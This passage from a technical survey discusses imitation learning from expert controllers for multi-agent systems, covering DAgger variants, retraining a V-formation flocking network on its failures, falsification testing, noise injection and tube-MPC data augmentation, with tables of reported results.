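| Solver time for the stored actions | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Steps stored per solution | Whole solution, with some pairs filtered out | 1 | Up to 32 |
| Pairs per solution with 32 agents | Varies | 32 | Up to 1,024 |
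| Solutions needed for 409,600 pairs | – | 12,800 | At least 400 |

They hypothesize that stuck agents need a sequence of correct actions to get free, but DAgger records only the first. In a blocked corridor, one agent may have to back out, turn into a side passage and wait there while another passes. A label for the first move helps little if the learner then moves forward again.

In principle, DAgger also provides labels for the later moves, because once the learner has picked up the first move, it reaches the next state and receives a label there. But the expert produces that label by solving the problem again from the new state, and the new solution may send the other agent back instead. Contradictory plans could therefore have contributed to the failure, along with the shortage of sequences.

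Shorter solver time is another possible cause of DAgger's failure. Its labels came from a two-second search, while both the original data and DDG's stored actions came from ten-second searches. Andreychuk and colleagues shortened DAgger's searches to keep its total time comparable with DDG's. At ten seconds each, the 12,800 solutions would have taken nearly 36 hours of solver time per round, instead of about seven. The comparison fairly tests what each method achieves with a given amount of computation, but it can't show that DAgger failed because it stored only one step. Storing just the first step of DDG's ten-second solutions would test that directly.

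The result may not carry over to flocking. An agent that drifts outwards needs much the same inward correction at each step, so single labels together teach a consistent response. Tolstaya and colleagues used DAgger to train successful flocking controllers, with an expert whose formula gives exactly one answer in each state.

### One demonstrator for several robots

A human expert can hardly steer several robots at once. *R2BC* (Round-Robin Behavior Cloning; Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025) lets the person control one robot at a time while the others run their current learned policies. The person moves to the next robot after each run, and after every few demonstrations each robot retrains on its own data by ordinary behaviour cloning.

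A demonstrator who steers the robot being taught encounters the other robots' mistakes but not the ones that robot would make on its own. This setup is the reverse of the driving tests in which one learned car moved among recorded ones. The data include responses to a partner that pushes too late, which demonstrations by a perfectly coordinated team would rarely contain.

Mattson and colleagues tested R2BC in simulation on four tasks for two or three robots: navigating to separate goals, balancing a package on a bar, pushing a mass through a corridor and moving a heavy package together. A controller trained by reinforcement learning provided the demonstrations. R2BC matched or beat behaviour cloning from joint demonstrations on all four tasks. They also report "similar performance" to DAgger and to DART, which adds noise to the demonstrator's actions, but they show these comparisons only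 as curves, without numerical differences. DAgger and DART both had an expert that could supply correct actions for the whole team, while each R2BC demonstration supplied them for one robot.

The advantage over joint cloning comes partly from giving each robot its own network, which improved joint cloning on the balancing and package-moving tasks even without any interaction during training. The interaction also matters, because results became unreliable when the other robots stood still or moved at random during the demonstrations. The demonstrator therefore seems to need partners that make the same kinds of mistakes as the learner.

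Mattson and colleagues also trained three real robots on 240 human demonstrations per method and task, collected in simulation. Without human help during the test, R2BC earned 3.25 times the reward of joint cloning in navigation and 5.9 times in pushing a block. Each ratio comes from five starting arrangements, and only the block-pushing result was statistically significant ($p = 0.013$, compared with $0.077$ for navigation). When a human could make one three-second correction per run, the navigation ratio was 3.92 and significant. These ratios compare R2BC only with joint cloning, not with DAgger or DART. They are large partly because the joint demonstrations were poor, since one person had to steer three robots with two game controllers.

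A centralized MPC can demonstrate for all agents at once, so it doesn't have the difficulty R2BC was designed to address. The approach could still make its labels faster to compute. With fifteen agents and a prediction horizon of ten steps, planning for one agent involves 20 unknowns instead of 300. The MPC would have to predict the other fourteen agents, but it could do this by simulating the known network they run.

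### Certified policies on a small car

DAgger requires a half-trained learner to steer, which is a drawback on real vehicles. In *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let a learned policy steer only if it has a certificate of stability. Their expert is an MPC that steers a small car around an indoor track at 0.15 metres per second. The MPC must obey its steering limits but can exceed its limits on the car's state for a penalty, so relabelling still works when the learner has strayed.

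After each DAgger round, the method trains a new network and accepts it if a computer can find a quadratic measure of the tracking error that shrinks at every step in a linear model of the car. If there is none, the method tries to adjust the network so that such a measure exists. If that also fails, it keeps the previous policy.

Vu and colleagues combine this with a training loss closely related to DAgger's theory. For each of the learner's steering actions, they re-solve the MPC problem with that action fixed as the first step and calculate how much the total cost rises. This increase is the quantity that $u$ bounds, measured here over the MPC's prediction horizon.

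| Training loss | Sideways error before DAgger (cm) | Sideways error after DAgger (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the expert's action | 5.65 | 4.66 |
| Extra MPC cost | 5.58 | 3.94 |
| Both, with a penalty for weak stability | 4.30 | 3.88 |

The MPC's error was 4.15 cm, so two of the learners followed the track more closely than their expert. The car's heading error fell only for the combined loss and rose slightly for the other two. Without a comparison with unrestricted DAgger, the results don't show how the restriction affected performance. Even the plain behaviour cloning policy passed the test, which suggests that the test excluded little in this simple task. A certificate for a whole flock would have to cover the coupling between agents, and a linear model near one steady state would not describe agents that start scattered.

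### A drone that got worse after the first round

*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) reports a much less successful case. A simulated drone had to fly through a forest to a series of waypoints using a camera with a 73-degree field of view. The expert was a planner with a complete map of the trees. A policy trained by behaviour cloning on about 5.5 million frames predicted the expert's velocity on held-out frames with a typical error of 0.02 metres per second, but the drone failed all 60 test missions.

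The network had learned to repeat its last command, which is almost always right on the expert's own flights because the expert's commands change so little from frame to frame. When Lee replaced the last command in the input with one from another frame, the output changed by 0.85 metres per second. Replacing the camera image changed it by only 0.01 metres per second.

Lee then ran three rounds of DAgger with 201 missions each. The expert labelled every state and took over when the drone came close to a tree, left its path or got stuck.

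| Learner | Success with the expert ready to take over | Success alone |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 73.6% | 0% |
| After round one | 82.6% | 21.1% |
| After round two | 94.0% | 12.8% |
| After round three, four versions | – | 11.1–15.6% |

The supervised success rate rose in every round, even though the learner got worse at flying alone after the first. DAgger's guarantee requires the expert's share of the flying to approach zero, but the learner did only about 50% of the flying in round one and 63–64% in the next two. The learner would therefore not have survived to reach many of the recorded states alone.

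Copying also persisted. The versions from round three were meant to prevent it by withholding the last command, withholding both that and the measured velocity, hiding both in half the frames, or giving more weight to frames where the command changes. Without the last command, the network copied its measured velocity instead. With neither input, it stopped copying but fitted the expert poorly. MAPF-GPT receives each agent's last five moves, so it could learn a similar shortcut.

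The learner may have been unable to reproduce the expert's labels. On its own flights, the expert moved in a direction that the camera could not see, or where the depth image was invalid, in only 3.7% of frames. In the states that the first DAgger learner reached, the expert's labels pointed in such directions in 34% of frames. The expert's map showed that the way was clear, but the learner had no access to that information. Relabelling therefore added the kind of states in which the learner was least able to reproduce the expert's actions. A run-time safety shield, with a memory of obstacles that had left the camera's view, later raised the first-round learner's success rate to 52.2%.

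Lee trained each version only once, so part of the fall from 21.1% to 12.8% may be due to chance in training. But none of the five later versions beat the one from the first round, and the typical error on the learners' own states stayed near 0.5 metres per second, about 25 times the error on the expert's states.

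## Retraining from starts that ended in failure

DAgger uses both the learner's successful runs and its failed ones. Engineers can instead concentrate on the failed runs, as Roy and colleagues did in their 2020 study of V-formation with a method they call counterexample-guided k-fold retraining. A counterexample is a run in which the learner does not form a V, and the method takes the first $k$ states of each one.

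### Seven agents and a shared network

The training flocks have seven agents. Each starts at a random position in a square 5 units wide, with both velocity components between 0.25 and 0.75. The expert is a centralized MPC with an adaptive prediction horizon, which lengthens whenever a short plan can't reduce the cost by a set amount. A longer horizon helps because a flock sometimes has to pass through a worse arrangement on its way to a V. Grosu and colleagues found plans that ended in a V from 45% of 10,000 random starts with a short, fixed horizon, and from about 95% of 8,000 with an adaptive one.

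Each expert run lasts 50 steps and yields 350 training pairs, one per agent per step. The shared network's 29 inputs are the relative positions and absolute velocities of the agent and its six nearest neighbours, in order of distance, plus the V-formation cost of those seven agents. In a seven-agent flock, every agent therefore observes the whole formation. The network takes 1.5 ms to choose one agent's acceleration, while the expert takes 1,730 ms to choose all seven agents' accelerations.

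A run counts as a success if the cost is at most 0.001 at the end. Retraining then works as follows:

1. Train a first network on expert runs from random starts.
2. Run the network from 10,000 new random starts and pick out the runs that fail.
3. Take the first $k$ states of each failed run and let the expert steer for 50 steps from each of them.
4. Retrain the network with the new data.
5. Test it on another 10,000 random starts. If the success rate has risen, go back to step 3 with the new failures. Otherwise stop.

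With $k = 10$, one failed run supplies $10 \times 50 \times 7 = 3{,}500$ new training pairs. As in MAPF-GPT-DDG, only the first state of each new expert run comes from the learner. But the expert restarts at a fixed set of steps, whereas in MAPF-GPT-DDG it restarts just before a jump in cost.

Long expert runs take a lot of computation. In the best experiment, the first round of retraining started from 992 failures with $k = 35$ and required about 1.7 million MPC solutions. Labelling every state of all 10,000 test runs, as in DAgger, would have required 500,000. Roy and colleagues did not compare the two methods, so their results don't show whether the longer runs justify the extra computation.

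### How much of a failed run to use

With $k = 1$, the expert would only solve the original starting state again. This adds a demonstration from a difficult start, but it may not help if the learner acts well at first and makes its decisive mistake at step 10. The expert's run from the original start might never pass through the state where the learner went wrong or the states that followed, whereas a larger $k$ includes these states.

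A very large $k$ adds states of doubtful value. A flock that has not formed a V by step 45 has only five steps left, too few to tell whether the learner could have succeeded from there with the usual 50. Late states can also result from a long series of mistakes, such as those that split a flock in two. Roy and colleagues' final network still failed in about 5% of runs, so their argument that the improved learner will never reach such states, and that training on them is wasted, is too strong. But each late state requires another 50 MPC solutions, so it makes sense to concentrate on the earlier ones.

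A recent study of driving, *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also found that the restart point matters. It improves a policy that learned to drive among copies of itself. When a car fails to reach its goal, the method returns to an earlier state and lets the same policy try again in several driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. The policy then learns from a successful retry. Restarting 10, 30 or 50 steps before the failure raised the benchmark score from 58.5 to 62.8, 65.2 or 64.6 respectively. Choosing the restart point for each failure from the policy's own estimates of future reward raised it to 66.6. In V-formation, the MPC's cost could guide the choice of restart point in a similar way.

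### Retraining compared with more ordinary data

Roy and colleagues ran the procedure four times. The last three experiments began with the same network and differed only in $k$.

| Expert runs from random starts | $k$ | Expert runs added by retraining | Success before (%) | After one round (%) | At the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | 10 | 34,780 | 85.07 | 89.03 | 91.12 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 40,670 | 90.08 | 91.10 | 93.04 |
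| 50,000 | 30 | 106,410 | 90.08 | 92.16 | 94.95 |
| 50,000 | 35 | 116,690 | 90.08 | 93.02 | 95.16 |

In the best experiment, retraining roughly halved the failure rate, from 9.9% to 4.8%. At 1,730 ms per solution, the new runs would have taken about 117 days of processor time, on top of 50 days for the original runs. With 10,000 test runs, each success rate has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so $k = 30$ and $k = 35$ are barely distinguishable. Both did clearly better than $k = 10$, but they also added more than twice as much data.

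To check whether the amount of data could explain the improvement, Roy and colleagues trained another network on about 160,000 expert runs, close to the total for the best retrained network, but all from random starts. This network succeeded in 90.51% of tests. More than tripling the ordinary data added only 0.4 points, while retraining added 5.1. The content of the retraining data therefore mattered more than its quantity, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of difficult starts from that of recoveries partway through a run.

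The advantage was larger in bigger flocks, even though all the training flocks had seven agents. The table below also includes a distributed MPC, in which each agent plans for itself and its six nearest neighbours without agreeing on a plan with the others. For larger flocks, Roy and colleagues raised the cost threshold and run length in proportion to the number of agents. The table omits the figures for 11 to 13 agents, which are conflicting in their paper.

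| Agents | Retrained network (%) | Network with ordinary data (%) | Distributed MPC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95.16 | 90.51 | 89.84 |
| 8 | 94.57 | 89.03 | 85.16 |
| 9 | 93.78 | 87.66 | 79.04 |
| 10 | 93.05 | 85.25 | 75.37 |
| 14 | 87.35 | 78.47 | 52.49 |
| 15 | 84.25 | 74.72 | 41.75 |
| 16 | 73.40 | 65.39 | 34.03 |

With fifteen agents, each observes only six of the other fourteen. Those six may often look like a broken or half-finished V, and retraining added many such arrangements to the data. This could explain why the advantage over ordinary data grew from under 5 points with seven agents to almost 10 with fifteen, but Roy and colleagues did not test this explanation.

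The distributed MPC did worse than the retrained network even with seven agents, when every agent had complete information. Its agents looked at most three steps ahead, and their separate plans could aim for different V formations. So the network's advantage at that size comes partly from copying an expert that plans for all the agents at once.

Roy and colleagues also estimated the retrained network's success rate from 396,140 runs for each flock size, using the statistical method from *Neural Flocking*. The estimates were 95.11% for seven agents and 84.19% for fifteen, so the results above were not due to lucky test batches.

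### Starts from a wider range

All those tests used starts from the training distribution. Roy and colleagues then tested the retrained network on starts from three other ranges, with 10,000 runs for each flock size.

| Width of starting square | Range of each velocity component | Success, 7 agents (%) | Success, 15 agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (training range) | 0.25–0.75 | 95.16 | 84.25 |
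| 6 | 0.40–0.80 | 94.28 | 82.19 |
| 8 | 0.35–0.95 | 91.84 | 78.33 |
| 10 | 0.10–0.90 | 87.63 | 75.46 |

For the widest range, they estimate that about a tenth of the new starts lie inside the training range, since the range of positions is four times as large and that of velocities about 2.6 times. A controller that had not generalized at all would then succeed in roughly 10% of runs, and they point out that 87.63% is far better. But their estimate applies to a single agent. A start is inside the training range only if all seven agents are, and the probability of that is

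$$\left(\frac{1}{4 \times 2.56}\right)^7 \approx \frac{1}{12{,}000{,}000}.$$

This calculation is too strict in one respect. The network receives relative positions, so the seven agents only have to fit into some square 5 units wide, wherever it is. Seven random points on a line 10 units long fit into a stretch of 5 units with probability $7/2^6 - 6/2^7 = 1/16$. This has to happen in both directions, and all fourteen velocity components have to be in range too, which gives

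$$\left(\frac{1}{16}\right)^2 \times \left(\frac{0.5}{0.8}\right)^{14} \approx 0.0000054,$$

or about 5 in a million. Among 10,000 test starts there was probably not a single one inside the training range. The network therefore generalized better than Roy and colleagues claim, because nearly all of its successes came from starts that the training distribution could not have produced.

Those starts may still have resembled states in the training data. Forming a V changes the agents' spacing and speeds, so even ordinary expert runs can leave the starting range. Retraining also added starts from up to 34 steps into a failed run, by which time the agents could have drifted well apart. Roy and colleagues tested only the retrained network on the wider ranges, so it is unclear how much retraining contributed to this robustness.

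Part of the drop from 95% to 88% may have occurred because wider starts are harder for any controller, not because the states were unfamiliar. Testing the expert from the same starts would show how much harder they are. Lack of time seems a less likely cause, since the average time to form a V in successful runs rose only from 19.7 to 20.9 steps, out of 50.

### Failures that retraining leaves behind

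The gains levelled off in every experiment. With $k = 35$, the first four rounds added 2.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 points, and the fifth added nothing. As the learner improves, the same 10,000 tests produce fewer failures to learn from, falling from 992 at the beginning to 484 after the fourth round. The procedure stops after the first round without an improvement. Chance alone could cause such a round when the gains are only a few times the standard error.

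In all four experiments, however, the last success rate equals the one before it to two decimal places, which would be extremely unlikely with a fresh batch of 10,000 starts in each round. The last figure may repeat the result of an earlier network that Roy and colleagues kept because retraining had not improved it. In that case, the data don't show whether further rounds would have helped.

Retraining also needs an expert that can solve the cases the learner failed. Grosu and colleagues tested the V-formation expert on seven birds that started in a smaller square, 3 units wide. It formed a V within 20 steps in 7,573 of 8,000 runs, and within 30 steps in 98.4% of another 1,000. The expert can therefore fail too, although these rates are not directly comparable with the learner's because the starting square and time limit are different. States from a failed run may be harder still. The number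 of expert runs that Roy and colleagues added matches the number of learner failures times $k$ almost exactly, so they seem to have kept every run, whether or not it ended in a V.

Wei and colleagues handled this problem by discarding retries that failed, caused new accidents for other cars or did not succeed a second time with different random choices. Only 41% of their restart points yielded an acceptable retry, and 88% of the selected retries passed the second test. The policy needed a better example to copy as well as another attempt. Returning to a state shortly before the failure and continuing ordinary training brought no benefit, with a score of 58.5 compared with 58.7 without restarts.

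Tests can also miss rare failures entirely. If one start in 100,000 leads to failure, a batch of 10,000 random starts has about a 90% chance of missing it. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tested a decision tree, distilled from a neural network, that balances a pole on a cart almost perfectly. It broke a safety limit from only 12 of 100 million random starts, so a test with 396,140 runs would have had less than a 5% chance of finding one of them.

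### Searching for failures deliberately

Falsification is the search for a starting state from which a controller breaks a requirement. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that this is easier than proving a controller safe, because it requires only one failing start rather than an exhaustive search. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), guided search found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system after random simulation had found none.

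Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied such a search to groups of agents. Their genetic algorithm begins with 200 random sets of starting positions, runs the agents from each and selects the two sets with the worst results. It combines these two, changes some positions at random and repeats. In the main task, agents must spread out over several landmarks without colliding. A run counts as a failure if its reward is as low as the worst 5% of random runs, so random testing fails 5% of the time by construction.

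When all the agents shared one network, the search raised the failure rate to 8.7% with two agents, 20.7% with three, 27.2% with four and 19.2% with five. With six agents, the rate reached only 5.2%. Even a guided search can apparently lose its advantage as the dimension of the starting state increases. Each search was also limited to 1,000 runs, in five generations of 200.

Gross and colleagues add a filter that keeps only starts where the agents' networks give unusually different estimates of future reward. All agents share the same reward, so their estimates should be similar. The filter worked well when one agent had to tell another which landmark to approach. The genetic search alone raised the failure rate to 8.0%, and adding the filter raised it to 18.2% with only about a seventh as many simulated runs. But with three agents and three landmarks, the filter reduced the rate from 20.7%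 to 5.9%. The filter also requires agents that learned by estimating rewards, so it wouldn't work with a network trained to copy accelerations, although the genetic search would.

*FairTest* (2026) describes two other methods that vary more than the starting positions or generate them differently. MASTest keeps a collection of test runs and changes the agents' actions at critical moments, while GMT trains a diffusion model on normal starting states and steers it towards unusual ones.

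The evidence that retraining from starts found by searching for failures improves a controller comes mostly from single agents. König and colleagues compute every state that a policy can reach from the permitted starts. If any of these states are unsafe, they trace back ten steps from them and begin half of the new training runs there. On the pole-balancing task, two rounds of this increased the average number of steps they could prove safe from 64 to 85. The same procedure with ordinary starts took ten rounds to achieve the same increase. However, the proofs ran out of memory in 40 of 48 experiments, and the cart and pole have only four state variables. A seven-agent flock has 28, so searching by simulation is more realistic there.

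Too much emphasis on failures can also reduce ordinary performance. In König and colleagues' experiments, retraining with targeted starts lowered the policy's average reward from 496 to 423, while retraining with only ordinary starts lowered it to 477. They suggest this happened because the training runs ended after 200 steps, while the reward is summed over 500. Roy and colleagues tested each retrained network on new random starts, so they would have noticed a similar drop.

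*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) also adds scenarios in which a ship's navigation policy fails to its training set. It cites a 2021 study that did something similar for multi-agent tasks, using Bayesian optimization to choose the scenarios. Both use reinforcement learning, so the policy has to discover how to handle the new cases, which an MPC expert could demonstrate directly.

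In multi-agent pathfinding, learners receive expert solutions to problems they fail, but those problems are randomly generated. *Pairwise is Not Enough* (2026) trains a network on 21,000 problems, far fewer than MAPF-GPT, and adds expert solutions where the network fails. Ren, Ewing and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Hardness in Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, list deliberately generating hard problems as an open challenge. They mean problems that take search algorithms a long time to solve, which may not be the ones a learned policy gets wrong.

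None of these studies combines a deliberate search for failing multi-agent starts with retraining on an expert's solutions. V-formation would be a convenient problem for testing this combination. The genetic search needs only a score for each run, and the final cost provides one. The MPC could then steer from the starts that the search finds. Engineers would need to check that the MPC forms a V from those starts before adding its runs to the training data.

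## Widening the demonstrations and training on longer rollouts

Relabelling and retraining from failures both require runs with a partly trained learner in control. Engineers can avoid this by making the expert's runs cover a wider range of states, or by changing what the learner is trained to predict and how it acts on its predictions.

### Disturbing the expert

In noise injection, the expert chooses an action, the simulator or robot adds a random disturbance before executing it, and the dataset records the action the expert intended. The disturbance pushes the group off its path, and the expert's next actions show how to return.

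In the earlier system, the state grows by 5% per step without control, the expert applies $u = -0.2x$, and every demonstration stays at zero. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 disturbs each action, the state varies around zero with a typical size of 0.019, and the recorded actions include the correction missing from the original demonstrations. The recorded actions must be the ones the expert intended, before noise is added, because the corrections have a typical size of only 0.004 and would be hard to detect under noise of 0.01.

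With an MPC expert, the noise requires no extra optimizations because the MPC already replans at every control step. The noise also keeps the data varied late in a run, when an undisturbed MPC would already have closed the gaps in the flock.

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, fit the noise to the learner's mistakes:

1. Collect demonstrations with the current noise.
2. Train a learner on all the demonstrations so far.
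3. Compare the learner's action with the expert's intended action at each step $t$ of the demonstrations. Call the difference $\delta_t$.
4. Set the covariance of the new noise to

$$\Sigma = \frac{\alpha}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\,\delta_t^{\top},$$

and go back to step 1.

The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ makes the noise largest in the directions where the learner errs most. The size of the noise is set by $\alpha$, a guess at the final learner's total squared error over a run. The noise does not help if the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data.

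Laskey and colleagues tested the method on four walking and running tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. It matched DAgger on all four, while behaviour cloning performed worse on two. On the hardest task, a humanoid, it took a third of DAgger's computation time, because DAgger retrained after every demonstration. The noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert.

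They also had four people teach a real robot to push objects aside and reach a bottle. After 40 demonstrations, behaviour cloning succeeded in 49% of trials. Replacing 30 of the 40 with demonstrations disturbed by noise raised success to 79% when $\alpha$ was three times the error measured so far, and to 72% when it was six times. The stronger noise may have made the robot too hard for people to control, a problem an MPC would not have.

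In a group, the noise also has to reflect any correlations between agents' errors. For fifteen agents, $\hat\Sigma$ is a 30-by-30 matrix that includes these correlations. Since copies of one network are likely to share errors, noise drawn independently for each agent could leave out the deviations that spread most easily. The comparison with R2BC tested DART only on teams of two or three robots.

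### Estimating the noise without the expert

DART needs new demonstrations whenever the noise changes, and someone has to guess $\alpha$. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) estimates both the shape and the size of the noise from recordings and a simulator. It obtains the shape by comparing the actions predicted by its learner, a diffusion policy for a robot arm, with recorded expert actions.

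Estimating the size is harder, because an unguided learner may take a different but valid route, which makes its distance from the recording meaningless. Wang and Kantor therefore pull the learner's actions partway back towards the expert's. They add noise to the expert's action and remove it with the diffusion model, which gives an action between the expert's and the learner's that is more likely to be valid than their average. They repeat this at 13 blending strengths, measure how far from the recorded path the arm settles, and extrapolate to an unguided learner.

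The method then adds noise of the estimated size to recorded states and labels each shifted state with a smooth movement back to the expert's path. A simple rule can generate these labels because the actions are joint positions. Wang and Kantor apply the method to corrections collected with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the expert decides when to take over. The table gives success rates on a simulated planar arm that must reach through narrow gaps.

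| Training data | After one round (%) | After five rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations only | 68.0 | – |
| HG-DAgger corrections | 79.9 | 87.3 |
| With small fixed noise | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| With the largest fixed noise | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| With calibrated noise | 82.0 | 89.3 |

The calibrated noise did about as well as the best fixed level, which Wang and Kantor could find only by trying several. The best level fell as the learner improved, so a noise level that helps early can hurt later. In a photorealistic simulation, calibrated noise raised success from 57.4% to 68.8% after one round, but the advantage shrank to about 5 points after the second, with standard errors of 4 to 5 points.

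The labelling rule would not apply directly to a flock. If one agent is displaced, an MPC may move its neighbours as well, and a controller trained with a rule that sends only the displaced agent back would not learn that response. Engineers could still use the estimated noise to choose the extra states and let the MPC label them.

### Why simple noise can be enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that noise injection prevents exponential growth even when the system is unstable without control, where the lower bounds rule out any method that uses only undisturbed demonstrations. Half of their demonstrations are ordinary runs. In the other half, random noise of size up to $\sigma$, equally strong in every direction, disturbs the executed actions. If $E_{\text{mix}}$ is the learner's average squared action error over both halves, then

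$$E_{\text{cl}} \le C\,\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\,E_{\text{mix}},$$

where $C$ does not depend on the horizon. The theorem requires the system to be incrementally stable under the expert, and the dynamics, expert and learner to be smooth. It also limits how large $\sigma$ can be, and the limit depends on how sharply the dynamics and the control laws bend.

Adding noise to the actions works because a learner's mistakes also enter the system through its actions. If noise in the actions barely moves the state in some direction, small action errors barely move it that way either, so the learner needs little data there. The data spreads most widely in the directions where the system amplifies errors. The theorem for well-spread data in the section on stability required far more variation, since it needed the data to vary in every direction.

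The ordinary runs matter because the noised ones may not pass close enough to the path the expert would take undisturbed. Zhang and colleagues construct pairs of experts that a learner could distinguish with a single ordinary run. With noised runs alone, any learner is very likely to have a closed-loop error of at least order $\sigma^4$ on one expert in the pair, unless the number of runs is enormous. With both kinds of run, engineers can use stronger noise without incurring this error.

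On a simulated running task, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger and DART, even though it collected all its data in a single batch. Recording the disturbed action instead of the intended one was catastrophic when the noise was strong. The share of clean runs made little difference as long as there were enough noisy runs. A more detailed version of the bound predicts this, because there the horizon multiplies only the chance that the learner makes a large error.

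In the DART experiments, by contrast, noise of equal strength in every direction did badly, perhaps because it was larger than the noise Zhang and colleagues used. Laskey and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 for each action coordinate, which gives a typical total size of 2.4 across the six coordinates of the running task. The strongest noise that Zhang and colleagues describe for that task has a total size of at most 1.

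For flocks, the smoothness assumption is the one most likely to fail. Zhang and colleagues note that MPC does not strictly satisfy it, though they expect the result to extend to piecewise smooth experts. When agents meet nearly head-on, noise would make the expert turn left in some runs and right in others, and a network trained on squared error could still average the two turns.

### Labels from a tube around the plan

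Some experts can label nearby states without solving anything new. A robust tube MPC plans a path for an ideal system without disturbances and adds a feedback law that steers the real system back towards it. If $\bar x$ and $\bar a$ are the planned state and action, the executed action is

$$a = \bar a + K(x - \bar x),$$

with a fixed matrix $K$. For disturbances up to a known limit, the real state stays inside a region around the plan, the tube. The MPC plans with tighter constraints, so that every state in the tube respects the original ones.

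The same formula gives the right action for any state in the tube, so engineers can generate as many labelled states as they want from one solution, using one matrix multiplication for each. In the one-dimensional example, where feedback multiplies deviations by 0.85, disturbances of up to 0.003 per step give a tube that reaches 0.02 on either side of the plan. Sampling states from this tube would supply the missing correction from a single demonstration at zero.

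*Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC* (2021) reports that this method needed fewer demonstrations than DAgger or behaviour cloning and produced more robust policies, even when those methods also trained on randomly varied conditions. Tagliabue and How (2022), in *Output Feedback Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation for Robust, Efficient Sensorimotor Policy Learning*, extended it to a drone that flies by camera. Their tube also allows for sensing errors, and a 3D model of the surroundings supplies the images for the extra states. In simulation, the drone learned to follow a trajectory from one demonstration, about a hundredth of what existing methods needed. Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC using Imitation*, trained a policy on a single demonstration under ideal conditions and transferred it to conditions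 with disturbances and model errors within the assumed limits. They also ran tests on real hardware.

This work concerns individual robots, and the tube would be more restrictive for a group. If disturbances can move each agent 0.3 units from its plan, the plan must keep every pair 2.6 units apart to guarantee a separation of 2, which leaves less room in a dense flock. The feedback law would also hold each agent to its planned position, whereas the flocking MPC doesn't penalize a shift of the whole flock. A learner trained on tube labels would therefore copy a somewhat different expert, one that resists harmless deviations as well as dangerous ones.

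### Matching the expert's slope

Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL* (Taylor series imitation learning), keep the original states but ask for more information in each. As in the pendulum study by Alsmeier and colleagues, the learner has to match the slope of the expert's control law as well as its actions, and higher derivatives can be added. With derivatives up to order $q$, the loss for one run is

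$$\sum_{j=0}^{q}\; \max_{t}\; \big\| \partial_x^{\,j}\big(\hat\pi - \pi^*\big)(x^*_t) \big\|,$$

where $j = 0$ is the ordinary action error and $j = 1$ compares slopes. In the one-dimensional example, the learner that always outputs zero matches every action but has a slope of 0 where the expert's is $-0.2$. One recorded state is enough to reveal the mistake.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, if the system is incrementally stable under the expert, a small loss of this kind on the expert's runs guarantees a small imitation error on the learner's own runs. The number of derivatives needed depends on how robust the expert is. When the learner can represent the expert exactly, the bound on the error shrinks roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. Adding the derivative terms improved behaviour cloning, DART and DAgger on a range of MuJoCo tasks.

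The MPC expert in the 2020 version of *Neural Flocking* maps 60 state coordinates to 30 accelerations, so it has 1,800 first derivatives at each state. Estimating them by shifting each coordinate in turn would mean solving the MPC problem 60 more times, which would take over a minute at 1.2 seconds per solution. Engineers can sometimes calculate the derivatives much faster from the equations that the optimal plan satisfies. The derivative does not exist where going left and going right are equally good. Noise injection provides similar information without derivatives. A smooth learner that matches the expert on the path and slightly beside it must also have nearly the same slope as the expert, and Zhang and colleagues' proof relies on this.

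Matching slopes along the original runs does not protect the controller against wind or an inaccurate model. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) train on the worst-case distribution of states within a set distance of the expert's path. They label a state $x$ near $x^*_t$ with $a^*_t$ plus the expert's slope times $x - x^*_t$. A tube label has the same form but takes its slope from a separately designed feedback law. They also add a safety term to the loss and an adaptive controller that cancels disturbances in flight, and test the result on a simulated drone.

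### Executing several actions in a row

In action chunking, the learner predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out several before observing again. Zhang and colleagues show that acting without feedback in this way can stabilize a learner whose feedback is wrong, although control engineers usually advise against it.

Suppose the state follows $x \leftarrow 0.9x + u$, so deviations fade if nobody interferes. The learner should push them down but has learned to push them up, with $u = 0.2x$. If it observes at every step, the deviation grows by 10% per step. Now let it predict a sequence in which each action is half the one before, namely $0.2x, 0.1x, 0.05x$ and so on, as if its own control were working. After $\ell$ steps without a new observation, the deviation has been multiplied by

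$$1.5 \times 0.9^{\ell} - 0.5 \times 0.5^{\ell}.$$

| Actions executed per observation | Deviation after 24 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.27 |

The wrong feedback acts less often, and the system's own stability has time to work in between.

The general theorem assumes that the dynamics are incrementally stable without a controller, that the controllers have finite Lipschitz constants, and that the predicted sequences would stabilize some imagined system, which may be very different from the real one. If the chunks are long enough, the closed-loop error is then at most a constant times the on-expert error, regardless of the horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the stability and Lipschitz constants. The guarantee does not apply to controllers that predict a long sequence but execute only its first action, as in MPC.

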